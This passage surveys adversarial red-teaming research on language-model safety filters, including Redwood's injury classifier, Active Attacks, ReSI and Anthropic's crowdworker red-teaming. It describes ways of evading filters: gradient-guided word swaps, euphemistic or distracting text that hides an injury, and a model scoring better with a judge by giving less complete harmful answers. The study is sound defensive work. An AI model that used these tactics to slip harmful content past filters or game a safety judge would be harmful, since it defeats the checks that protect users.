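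In a test on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, one interface divided the work between a person and a program that replaces words to change the classifier's answer. In one mode, the program picks up to five important words and the person chooses a replacement for each. In another, the person edits freely while colours mark the words that most affect the classifier's answer. In one published example, the program found a good word to replace but substituted a rare word that made no sense there. A person put an ordinary adjective in the same place and changed the classifier's answer with almost the same confidence.

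The results come from a pilot in which You and Lowd used the system themselves and produced 532 examples. With its help, they fooled the classifier about as often as the program did alone, and more often than when they edited unassisted. They also rated their edited examples as more grammatical and plausible than the program's. But they were rating their own work, and they didn't report the time per example or train a model on the examples. A full user study was still pending. Redwood's rewriting tool divides the work similarly, and the evidence for it is stronger.

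### One writer or several

Working with a colleague may also help a writer. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions to fool a question-answering model on Dynabench. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing. They worked alone, in pairs or as a group of three.

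| Writers in the session | Questions | Marked as fooling the model | Person-minutes per success | Clock minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 26 | 26 |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 46 | 23 |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 74 | 25 |

The last column, calculated from the published times, hardly changes. Sessions produced successes at about the same rate regardless of how many people took part, so adding a second writer nearly doubled the person-hours per success. The writers' confidence ratings were only weakly to moderately correlated. The writers suspect that they spent much of the extra time debating which questions would work.

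These numbers are small and come from a comparison without random assignment. Practice also seems to have mattered, since the solo success rate rose from zero to 61% over four sessions. Romero Diaz and colleagues still recommend some teamwork because it made the job less tedious. They suggest drafting questions alone, then ranking and improving them together. That would also keep one confident person from steering everyone towards the same trick.

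The trained linguists appear to have faced much the same ELECTRA model as the online workers in the suggestion experiment. Unassisted workers spent about a minute on each question and 81 minutes on each confirmed model failure. The linguists, working alone, spent 11 minutes on each question and 26 on each success. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the group had yet verified the linguists' successes, but it is a reason not to judge writers by how many examples they submit per hour. The linguists also warn that many of their successful questions were so contorted that no real user would ask them.

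### Imitating human attackers

Once people have found some failures, a program can generate more like them. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They started with the 16,900 examples from the first round of Adversarial NLI, where workers wrote statements to fool BERT, and trained the language model T5 to imitate these statements. They then trained BERT on both the human examples and the imitations, and tested it on the two later rounds of Adversarial NLI. T5 was about as capable as BERT on this task, so any gain was unlikely to come from using a stronger model to generate the imitations.

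The first of two methods, *direct imitation*, trains T5 to write the statement that a worker wrote, given the passage and label. The second, *imitation and controlled exploration*, adds a small classifier that steers T5 towards the intended label as it generates each word. This second method often recombines phrases from different human attacks. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Added to the human examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
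|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Word swaps by TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Word swaps by BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Imitation and controlled exploration of ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Imitation and controlled exploration of human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

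Imitating human attacks raised accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 points. The task has three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%, and BERT went from no better than guessing to somewhat better. The other methods all lowered accuracy on the first round, and all but controlled exploration of ordinary examples lowered it on the second. None lowered it on the third, and controlled exploration of ordinary examples raised it by 4 points. The paper's general claim that such attacks degrade robustness is therefore too strong.

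The gains were smaller for hate speech. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful message above a random harmless one. Controlled exploration raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on attacks from the round it imitated. On the next two rounds, AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, gains about the size of the standard errors. Direct imitation did not improve AUC on the later rounds.

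The researchers checked the labels on 100 examples from each method and found that 78% were correct for controlled exploration, 51% for TextFooler and 39% for direct imitation. Adding direct imitations still improved BERT, while adding TextFooler's examples mostly made it worse. The researchers call this surprising and don't have a tested explanation. The errors may partly cancel out, or BERT may benefit from seeing the workers' phrasing even when the label is wrong. Relying on this for a safety filter would be risky, because a threat mislabelled as harmless trains the filter to let threats through.

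To find out how many human examples the method needs, the researchers trained the direct-imitation generator on samples of different sizes and had it write 10,000 statements each time. With 100 human examples, BERT did worse on all three rounds than it had without imitations. With 1,024, it gained 4 points on the second round and almost 7 on the third. Increasing the sample to 8,192 added almost nothing on those rounds, but using all 16,900 added another 2 to 4 points.

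No one attacked the improved BERT, which is the experiment's main weakness. Workers wrote the later rounds years before this training, on the same platform and with the same instructions as the first. New writers might have found the improved model just as easy to fool. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary examples.

*Rapid Response* (2024) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks that attackers have just begun using. After observing a few examples, a developer uses a program to generate many variations, a step the paper calls *proliferation*, and fine-tunes a protective filter on them. On the paper's own benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of both observed and unobserved kinds of jailbreak, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

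T5 needed far more than a few examples, perhaps because it had to learn from them how to write an attack, while a newer language model can already rewrite a prompt in many ways. In either case, somebody has to notice the original attack. *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection of jailbreaks as a problem for further research. Until that problem is solved, the method can quickly generate more examples similar to a known failure, but the developer depends on users, testers or luck to find the failure.

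### Redwood's case against training an attacker

A developer could try to avoid this dependence by training a language model to find failures from scratch, rewarding it whenever it produces a harmful message that the filter passes. Redwood considered this for its injury classifier but decided against it.

Redwood's argument assumes that the attacker and the classifier start from the same pretrained model and so have roughly the same knowledge. If the attacker can learn to write a certain set of injurious passages reliably, a classifier with equivalent training data should be able to learn to recognize and block them, so they would no longer be adversarial examples. Redwood's researchers said the argument might be worth testing, but they found the approach so unpromising that they never trained such an attacker.

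The argument too readily assumes that a classifier has already learned what it could learn. Adversarial training exists to close that gap, so an attacker is useful if it finds harmful messages that the classifier could recognise but doesn't yet. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect the attacks to run out eventually than to expect them to fail from the start.

Sinha's experiment gives some support to this reading. T5 and BERT were trained on the same human attacks, yet 87% to 88% of T5's correctly labeled imitations still fooled BERT. The experiment isn't an exact test, because T5 and BERT are different pretrained models and people had to identify the correct labels.

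An attacker may also have an advantage that the argument leaves out. The marketplace writer knows that her remark about expensive windows is a threat because she started with an open threat and disguised it, while the filter receives only the finished message. Disguising a threat can be easier than recognising a disguised one, much as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring their product. A trained attacker could also start with open threats and disguise them, but someone would have to check that the reworded messages were still threats.

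Redwood's argument is strongest for failures that neither model can detect. If neither has learned that a question about someone's dog can be a threat, the attacker might generate such a threat by accident but couldn't identify it as a successful attack. A person or a more capable model would have to label it.

### Retraining the target to move the attacker on

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a more capable judge. The attacker writes a prompt, and a second language model (the target) answers it. The judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 2 with 8 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, and the attacker receives that probability as its reward.

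An attacker that only maximised this reward could repeat one successful prompt forever. The researchers instead train it to sample prompts in proportion to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p_ref(x) is the probability of prompt x under an ordinary language model, r(x) is the average reward for x, and β controls how much the reward matters. The first factor keeps the prompts readable. In principle, the attacker should visit every kind of successful prompt. In practice, earlier attackers trained this way found a few easy kinds and rarely left them.

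The remedy is to make the easy kinds stop working. The loop has four steps:

1. The attacker trains against the current target, and the program saves every prompt whose reward passes a threshold.
2. The target writes a refusal to each saved prompt and trains on the refusals.
3. The program resets the attacker to its original weights and clears the memory it trains from.
4. The new attacker starts on the retrained target, for five rounds by default.

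Suppose β is 0.1, and two equally readable prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. The attacker should write the first about e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as the second. If retraining lowers the first prompt's reward to 0.1, the attacker should instead write the second about 55 times as often as the first. Retraining pushed human writers towards new tricks in Wallace's 20-round experiment for the same reason.

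To test the method, the researchers trained each of four targets on 1,024 prompts from one attack method, then attacked it with prompts from all the methods. On average, the targets resisted 39.6% of attacks before training, 91.0% after training on prompts from the same kind of attacker without the retraining loop, and 99.7% with the loop. The extra retraining added 6% to the computing time.

The new attacker also exposed failures that the ordinary attacker had missed. Targets trained on the ordinary attacker's prompts still failed on 31.28% of the new attacker's prompts, while targets trained on the new attacker's prompts failed on 0.07% of the ordinary attacker's. Yun and colleagues describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but dividing by a number so close to zero makes the ratio almost meaningless. The 31.28% is a more informative measure of how much the ordinary attacker missed.

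The prompts were also useful for training other models, including much larger ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on prompts found against the smallest target raised the share of attacks it resisted to 99.3%, compared with 70.5% when the prompts came from the ordinary attacker. A developer could therefore save compute by searching for attacks on a small model and using them to train a large one.

Diversity is harder to assess. The ordinary attacker's prompts looked varied by a standard measure of text similarity, but many asked for the same kind of private information. The researchers therefore also compared prompts by Llama Guard's harm categories. Variety on this measure rose from round to round and levelled off after about five rounds. However, the measure can't detect new kinds of harm because the list of categories is fixed.

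This loop is a partial test of Redwood's argument. The attacker and the smallest target came from the same base model, but about 87% of the attacker's prompts drew a harmful answer from the original target, so sharing a base model didn't prevent a trained attacker from finding failures. After training, that target resisted 99.3% of attacks from all the methods, which is also what we would expect in the long run if Redwood's argument is right.

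But Redwood wanted to attack a classifier, and in this experiment the classifier is the judge. If the target gives a harmful answer that Llama Guard scores as harmless, the attacker gets no reward, so nothing steers the loop toward similar answers. To use the method on the marketplace filter, the developer would need a better filter as the judge. This makes sense if the better filter is too slow or expensive to run on every message. If the developer has no better filter, people have to judge the results.

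### Repeating the whole process automatically

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of training method as well as the attacks. In each round, it first runs three automated attack methods against a target model and keeps the successful attacks. It then tests combinations of attack source and training method on a small scale, typically with 512 attacks each. Up to two combinations go on to full training, where GPT-4o helps choose adjustments.

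An updated model replaces the target only if it is safer and its rates of answering harmless requests and of following instructions each stay within 3 percentage points of the original model's. The process stops after three rounds or when no update qualifies.

The table shows the results for four models, as percentages before and after the whole process. WildJailbreak uses attacks from the same collection as the training prompts, while X-Teaming adapts its attack over several messages and was not used in training.

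| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | X-Teaming attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05 → 0.45 | 80.50 → 16.98 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15 → 2.60 | 100.00 → 27.67 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15 → 0.70 | 98.74 → 37.74 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10 → 0.35 | 64.78 → 43.40 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

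The X-Teaming results are the most informative because the attack method was new to the trained models. The figures for harmless requests are less independent because some of the test requests were also used to decide which updates to accept. Each result comes from a single run. Ministral also lost 5 points on a test of scientific reasoning.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from repeating the process. Safin-1 accepted only one update, so repetition can't explain its gains. The researchers also tested MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Against X-Teaming, MAGIC did as well as the full process on Qwen but barely helped DeepSeek, where 97.48% of attacks still succeeded. The Qwen result is further evidence that training against a learned attacker can help, but the benefit can vary greatly between models.

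The process stopped when these attack methods and training recipes no longer produced an acceptable improvement, although X-Teaming was still succeeding on 17% to 43% of its goals. The end of such a loop is therefore not evidence that few failures remain.

### When a program replaces the labeller

All these automated loops depend on a program that decides whether an attack worked. Even a simple rule can make systematic mistakes. Dynabench counted the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the writer's answer. Romero Diaz and colleagues judged that 55 of their 100 questions fooled the model, but the rule missed 10 of those. It often accepted incomplete answers. In one case, the model named a film when the correct answer was its sequel, and the rule accepted the answer because the two titles shared enough words.

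Language models can judge meaning more flexibly, but developers still have to decide what counts as a failure. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. Under their scoring guide, an answer can contain explicitly prohibited content and still get a 4 if it doesn't fully carry out the request. Such answers therefore count as safe, both during attack collection and in tests of the finished model. A model could do better on the test by making its harmful answers slightly less complete.

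False alarms cause a different problem, which grows as the target improves, just as wrong labels do with human writers. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If only 10 of the target's 1,000 answers are harmful, about two thirds of the answers the judge flags are harmless, and training on those mistakes teaches the target to refuse reasonable requests.

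A trained attacker can make this worse because it earns the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure. Some of the prompts published by Yun and colleagues are short questions about whether a certain attitude is wrong, which a person might ask for good reasons. The researchers found that their trained model kept its general abilities on six standard tests, but none of these measures how often it refuses harmless questions. They also repeated the experiment with a different judge, but the paper gives exactly the same success rate and error margin for both judges. This may be a copying error, so the check is less reassuring than it looks.

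Using one judge to collect attacks and another to test the result would expose some of these mistakes, although two judges trained on similar data may make the same ones. A developer can also have people label a random sample of the answers that the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed. The flagged sample needs few labels and directly estimates the rate of false alarms. Missed failures take more labels to find because, once the target has become fairly safe, nearly every answer in the other sample will be harmless, and finding one failure will again take about 1/p labels, as in random labelling.

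## The injury-classifier project at Redwood Research

In 2022, Redwood Research used several of these methods in one project. Contractors attacked a classifier by hand and with a software tool, a language model paraphrased their attacks, and labellers judged every result. Redwood hoped to build a classifier in which nobody could find a mistake, but fell well short. Later that year it published a correction saying its first account had been too positive.

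### The task

A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then scored the new sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model wrote another, up to 100 times. The stories came from an archive of fan fiction. Ziegler told Filan that a sorting mistake had filled the language model's training data with stories about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy, so the injuries may have been less varied than in fiction generally.

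Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to look for a new physical injury to a living person or animal, at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, and so did news that an existing injury was worse than the earlier text suggested. An implied injury also counted if that was the most natural reading of the sentence.

Redwood used injuries in stories, which harm nobody, as a stand-in for something a future AI system must never do even once, such as hacking the data centre it runs in.

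The task allowed Redwood to be extremely cautious, because a story can continue in many ways. Redwood set the thresholds so that the filter discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury. This meant rejecting 50% to 60% of the sentences the language model proposed. Raters still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The marketplace filter can't be this cautious, because blocking half of all messages would force innocent customers to rewrite theirs.

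### Three sources of adversarial data

Redwood trained its first classifier, the baseline, on 166,210 ordinary passages. Injuries are rare in fiction, so Redwood picked passages likely to contain them, for example by looking for "sliced" near a word like "sword" but not near "bread". It then collected three kinds of adversarial data. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published percentages.

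| Source | Training passages | Labelled injurious | Injurious passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% | 16,600 |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

For the first kind, contractors typed a passage into a web page, watched its score and submitted it if the score fell below 0.05 and they believed the passage contained an injury. They could write any fourth sentence, including ones the language model would almost never produce. Redwood allowed this because it was preparing for systems that might deliberately try to get past a filter.

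GPT-3 then paraphrased the handwritten passages, producing about eight versions of each that the classifier accepted. Labellers found that only a fifth of these still contained an injury. The 12,514 paraphrases therefore yielded fewer adversarial examples than the 4,904 rewrites. Redwood also trained the classifier on the passages without injuries, correctly labelled.

To compare the sources, Redwood trained four classifiers. The first used only ordinary passages, the second added the handwritten passages, the third also added the paraphrases, and the fourth also added the rewrites. Each time, Redwood randomly removed as many ordinary passages as it added, keeping the total at 166,210, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

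### The rewriting tool

Writing attacks from scratch was hard. Euphemisms and double negatives didn't fool the classifier, and the contractors had to learn the rules, including whether a zombie counts as a living person. Surge AI, a labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, says it looked for people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience.

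The tool gave contractors a starting point and suggestions:

1. The contractor receives a passage that already contains an injury, along with its current score.
2. The tool highlights the words most likely to affect the score.
3. The contractor clicks on a word, or on the gap between two words. A language model proposes words that would fit there, and the tool lists them in order of how far each would lower the score.
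4. The contractor picks a word that keeps the injury, or edits the text by hand.
5. Once the score is below the limit and the passage still clearly contains an injury, the contractor submits it for labelling.

The highlighting uses the size of a gradient:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

Here f is the classifier's output and eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the model. A large sᵢ means that a small change to those numbers would change the output a lot. sᵢ is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing a word, because a replacement changes the numbers by a large amount.

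Ziegler and colleagues published a record of one attack on the classifier trained with handwritten examples. It started with a soldier looking through binoculars for survivors and remarking that he had expected to search over a hundred bodies.

| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Original passage | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words, including a rifle in place of the binoculars | 0.27 |
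| 3:42 | More suggested words throughout | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | Clause about finding a survivor, added by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Suggested words near the end | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | Ending rewritten by hand | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | More suggested words near the end | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | Small correction by hand | 0.0026 |
| 3:50 | Longer ending, by hand and with suggestions | 0.0020 |

Twice, the writer made the passage more sensible and the score went up, and the suggestions then lowered it again. The finished version, which took 23 minutes, still has a hundred rotting bodies, but it also has a lone wanderer smuggling people to a border.

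### How much harder the classifier was to fool

In the final test, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was. Other contractors checked the results. With the tool, a successful attack took 13 minutes on average against the baseline and 26 minutes against the classifier trained on all three sources. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes.

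Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the effort needed for an attack, with or without the tool. The gain without the tool shows that the classifier had learned more than how to resist the substitutions the tool usually suggested. But unassisted writers had also supplied some of the training data, so both tests used kinds of attacker that the classifier had already been trained against.

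By the same figures, the tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. An earlier, informal comparison had suggested a factor of ten, because one contractor produced a success every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in 3.5 hours without it. A single success is very weak evidence, compatible with a true rate of one every 40 minutes, which would make the advantage about twofold.

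Redwood also tested each classifier on the attacks written against the others. The final classifier blocked most attacks aimed at the earlier classifiers. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining failures seem to have existed from the start. This is evidence against the kind of forgetting that Shirali and colleagues warn about, at least over a few rounds of training.

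### What the paraphrases and the rewrites bought

The time per attack rose with each data source Redwood added. The paper's chart includes the two middle classifiers, but its text gives exact figures only for the first and last, so the text doesn't show how much of the extra 13 minutes came from the paraphrases and how much from the rewrites.

Partway through data collection, Redwood retrained the classifier on the rewrites it had so far, and the time needed for each new successful rewrite rose from 13 to 22 minutes. This suggests that a few thousand rewrites at most were enough to make the next ones much harder to produce. It wasn't a controlled comparison, because contractors were gaining experience and the classifier was less strict than in the final test, accepting passages with scores up to 0.05.

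Paraphrases were much cheaper. Redwood paid about 33 cents a label, and one paraphrase in five contained an injury, so each confirmed adversarial example cost about $1.60 to label, compared with about $8 for a rewrite against the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues think paraphrasing helped because people can judge a passage faster than they can write one. But every paraphrase started from one of the same 1,492 passages, so this step probably increased the number of examples much more than their variety.

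The experiment slightly favours the rewrites, since the main test used the same tool that had produced them. It also did not include a classifier trained on rewrites without paraphrases. A developer choosing between rewrites and paraphrases would need that classifier or, better still, two classifiers trained on data that cost the same to collect.

### Why the ordinary test could not separate the classifiers

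Redwood also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new in-distribution passages, of which labellers marked 2,447 as injurious. The baseline, third and fourth classifiers each missed two of these, and the second missed three.

If adversarial training had halved the failure rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To expect even 20 misses from the baseline, Redwood would have needed to label about a million passages, and its labellers had already read each of the 100,033 passages at least twice.

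The number of misses also isn't quite the failure rate of the whole system. Some story openings lead to violence so often that the filter rejects nearly every proposed sentence. The language model then tries many times, and each try is another chance for an injury to slip through. Redwood corrected for this by giving each accepted passage the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\text{share of sentences accepted after opening } x}$$

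An opening with one acceptable sentence in 20 gets a weight of 20, so a miss there counts 20 times as much as a miss after an opening where the filter accepts everything. The failure rate is the total weight of the misses divided by the total weight of all accepted passages. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two passages, but because of the weighting, their estimated failure rates were 0.0030% and 0.0022%. The 95% intervals run from zero to 0.0070% for the baseline and from zero to 0.0056% for the final classifier, and Redwood warned that these are probably too narrow.

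The four classifiers missed four different passages in total, and the researchers considered only one a clear injury, a remark implying that a character named Alex had died. Only the final classifier caught that one, which is the hoped-for result but rests on a single passage. One of the final classifier's misses was a comment that someone hadn't looked so good lately, which could have meant he was drunk.

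Redwood also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them miss many more injuries, and still saw no meaningful difference. This makes it less likely that the strict threshold obscured a large improvement on ordinary stories. The adversarial passages may have been too different from ordinary ones to improve the classifiers' performance on them.

### Why the attacks were borderline

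Redwood instructed contractors to lower the score as much as they could while keeping an injury in the passage. The easiest way to do this is usually to make the injury less obvious. A marketplace writer with the same instructions might end up with a remark about glass that isn't a threat.

In one rewrite that fooled the final classifier, the opening describes a woman slitting someone's throat, and a companion teases her for making hard work of it. She shrugs and replies that he had made it look easy the day before, which implies an earlier killing that a reader could easily miss. Surge AI describes two tactics that contractors used repeatedly. They wrote that something had to happen to prevent an injury and then that it didn't happen, or they used poetic description, such as calling blood "wine-colored wetness".

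Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.391% of the ordinary ones. Even the lower rate would mean about 390 disputed passages in the ordinary test, far more than the two or three misses the test was meant to compare. Disputed labels in the adversarial data give the classifier inconsistent examples of where the boundary lies.

Redwood tried to correct the problem during collection by showing contractors how labellers had judged their work. At first, labellers answered "Yes" for 40% of the rewrites, "Unsure" for 30% and "No" for 30%. By the end, the figures were 70%, 20% and 10%, though many of the "Yes" passages were still borderline.

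The "Unsure" answers probably also explain a discrepancy between Redwood's publications. Redwood put the share of injurious rewrites in the training data at 62% in the paper and 79% in the later correction. It counted "Unsure" as injurious when training the classifier, and adding those answers to the 62% would give about 79%. Neither publication explains the difference, so anyone citing either number should say which publication it comes from.

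Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers in the final tests had no "Unsure" option. They had to choose "Yes" or "No", so some ambiguous passages were counted as successful attacks. This also affects the 13- and 26-minute times for finding an attack. The contractors' attacks tended to be more ambiguous against stronger classifiers, so the time needed to find a *clear* injury may have more than doubled.

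### Redwood's correction

Ziegler published the correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), under his forum account name, dmz. He wrote that the classifier was not robust and that the first announcement had given a misleading impression. The post contains two new measurements and several explanations that Redwood had not tested.

In the first measurement, the final classifier missed an obvious injury. A member of the team used the tool for about 40 minutes and got a passage past it in which a man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The passage opens with a peaceful garden scene, and after his eyes explode the man recites a list of patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The paper describes a near-identical attack, with an exploding heart, that took about an hour.

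The classifier seems to have missed this injury because the irrelevant words around it outweighed it. The injury is obvious, so a slightly misplaced decision boundary doesn't explain the failure. The example shows that training a classifier on subtle injuries doesn't ensure that it will catch obvious ones.

The second measurement used the rewrites that Redwood had kept out of training. With a cut-off probability of 0.5, the classifier labelled more than 99% of them harmless. The post calls this a failure to fit the adversarial data, but it is strictly a failure to generalise, because a model can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

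This looks inconsistent with the paper, where the final classifier missed very few of the held-out rewrites. The threshold explains the difference. With a threshold near 0.002, a passage that scores 0.01 is blocked even though the classifier gives it a 99% chance of being harmless. Training had apparently raised the rewrites' scores slightly without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them.

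This fits one of dmz's untested explanations, that the classifier had mostly learned to recognize the style of the attacks. Both of the paper's tests of robustness count only missed injuries, so a classifier that flagged all contorted prose would do well on them. A developer could check this by asking writers for equally contorted but harmless passages and counting how many the classifier flags.

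### Whether a larger model would have done better

Critics of the first announcement objected that doubling an attacker's time is a small gain for a project that had hoped to make attacks nearly impossible. The arithmetic supports them, because even if every further round of training doubled the time again, it would take about 11 more rounds to get from 26 minutes to 1,000 hours. Redwood's researchers agreed that they had made more progress on attacking than on defending, and blamed the result partly on the classifier's size. With 304 million parameters, it was too small to learn much from a few thousand rewrites.

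Quintin Pope, a commenter on the correction, gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, a far larger model. GPT-3 missed the injury when he asked directly, but found it when he told it to go through the text sentence by sentence. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because Redwood had built the attack for a different model. He considered the relevant test to be how easily someone with the tool could find a failure in GPT-3.

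Thomas is right about the test, but Pope's result is still informative. The passage also fooled GPT-3 when it answered immediately, so the distraction wasn't unique to Redwood's classifier, and having GPT-3 reason in words first removed it. However, Pope adjusted his instructions to get reliable answers and tried only one passage. He also pointed out that the tool would be hard to use against a model that reasons this way, because there is no single score to trace back to each word of the passage.

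The model's small size probably explains much of its failure to recognise indirect injuries, which requires understanding the scene. Size is a less convincing explanation for the tool's success. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do substantially better but to remain in "qualitatively the same situation", because the best models of the time still missed things that people understand. Redwood's experiment can't show how much size mattered, because the disputed labels and repeated tactics were also present.

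### The proposed remedies

One remedy proposed in the correction is to retrain the classifier much more often, because Redwood updated it only once while collecting rewrites. Experiments by Wallace and colleagues and by Yun and colleagues support this, but neither group measured whether the gains carry over from borderline failures to flagrant ones.

The post also recommends training on the worst failures, and paying or instructing writers to produce them. This would remove the pressure on writers to produce ambiguous examples, and clearer injuries should be easier to label, but each example would probably take longer to write. A developer would also have to vary the distracting material, or the classifier might learn to block lists of patrol vehicles and still miss a death hidden in a recipe.

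Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad for a fair test. He would now use a narrow definition to count failures and a wider one for training, which leaves a safety margin between them. The marketplace developer could likewise train the filter to block anything that might be a threat, but count a failure only when the filter lets through a message that every labeller considers a threat.

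The most ambitious proposal is to choose a task in which only a competent model can fail badly. Redwood's classifier could let an injury through by misunderstanding the story. Hacking a data centre takes skill and planning, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. This makes sense for studying deliberate misbehaviour, but it doesn't help with an ordinary content filter, where attackers exploit misunderstandings.

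No published project appears to have repeated the injury experiment with these changes or with a larger classifier. When a commenter asked why Redwood had stopped, dmz replied that changing the task would mean almost starting again, and that the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks. In those tasks, a program could check whether the model had failed, which allows many more rounds of attack and retraining. But it also removes the labellers, so researchers can't learn from the results how to get clear examples from human writers.

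## Studies of what collected attack sets cover

Redwood's contractors wrote thousands of attacks but kept using the same few tactics, which the size of the collection didn't show. Other researchers have examined finished collections to find out what kinds of failure they include. They can't calculate coverage directly without a full list of failures, so they use indirect measures.

### Measuring coverage after collection

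One substitute is a taxonomy, a list of categories often arranged as a grid. A grid for the marketplace filter might have five rows for what the sender threatens (property, pets, family, job or reputation) and four columns for how the threat is disguised (as a remark about costs, as an innocent-looking question, in slang, or by spreading it over several messages). A person or program assigns each attack to one of the 20 cells, and the researchers count the cells that contain at least one attack.

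Researchers can also let a program find the groups. A language model turns each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then sorts the embeddings into clusters.

A more practical test is to leave one family of attacks out of training. For example, the developer might train the filter on everything except threats in song lyrics, then measure how many of those threats it blocks.

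Two invented sets of 1,000 adversarial examples show how these measures can give conflicting results. Set A has 989 remarks about the cost of repairing property and one example in each of 11 other cells. Set B has 100 examples in each of 10 cells.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cells filled, out of 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Effective number of cells | 1.02 | 10 |
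| Clusters | 14 | 9 |
| Threats in song lyrics blocked after training | 15% | 55% |

Set A fills more cells, although nearly all of it is one trick. The *effective number* of cells corrects for this. If pᵢ is the share of examples in cell i, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum is the chance that two examples drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same cell. That chance is about 98% for set A, so its effective number is barely above 1. It is 10% for set B, which gives an effective number of 10.

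Even the effective number depends on the grid. A cell can contain several tricks, and a trick that fits no category ends up under "other" or in the wrong cell. Clustering needs no list of categories, but clusters tend to follow subject matter. The filter makes the same mistake on Set A's remarks about windows, cars, boats and pianos, yet these could easily form separate clusters. The number of clusters also depends on settings the researcher chooses, and clustering can't reveal attacks that nobody wrote.

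Holding one attack family out of training and testing on it comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but the result depends on how closely that family resembles the others. The test also needs harmless messages, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Unlike the Good-Turing method, none of these measures estimates how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind.

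### What crowdworkers chose to attack

The best-known early collection comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. *Red teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. The workers held short conversations with a language model and tried to make it say harmful things. They received a few example topics but otherwise chose what to attack.

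About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some saved effort by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term that begins with a given letter and refers to a given group. With 40 groups and 26 letters, one template gives 1,040 attacks. The researchers paid most workers a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded this kind of repetition.

Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how harmful an answer each worker could typically get, and found some workers far more effective than others. Their main comparisons between models held up after they adjusted for skill and for the most prolific workers. This adjustment makes the comparisons fairer, but it doesn't add the attacks that a wider group of skilled people might have written.

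To see what the workers had covered, the researchers mapped embeddings of all the attacks and labelled the groups by hand. They found the expected attempts to get offensive language, 916 attempts to get personal information, and smaller groups about animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Reviewers also tagged 1,000 of the conversations with up to two of 20 topics. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common tags, but so was "Other", and the researchers concluded that a fixed list of topics was unlikely to be complete.

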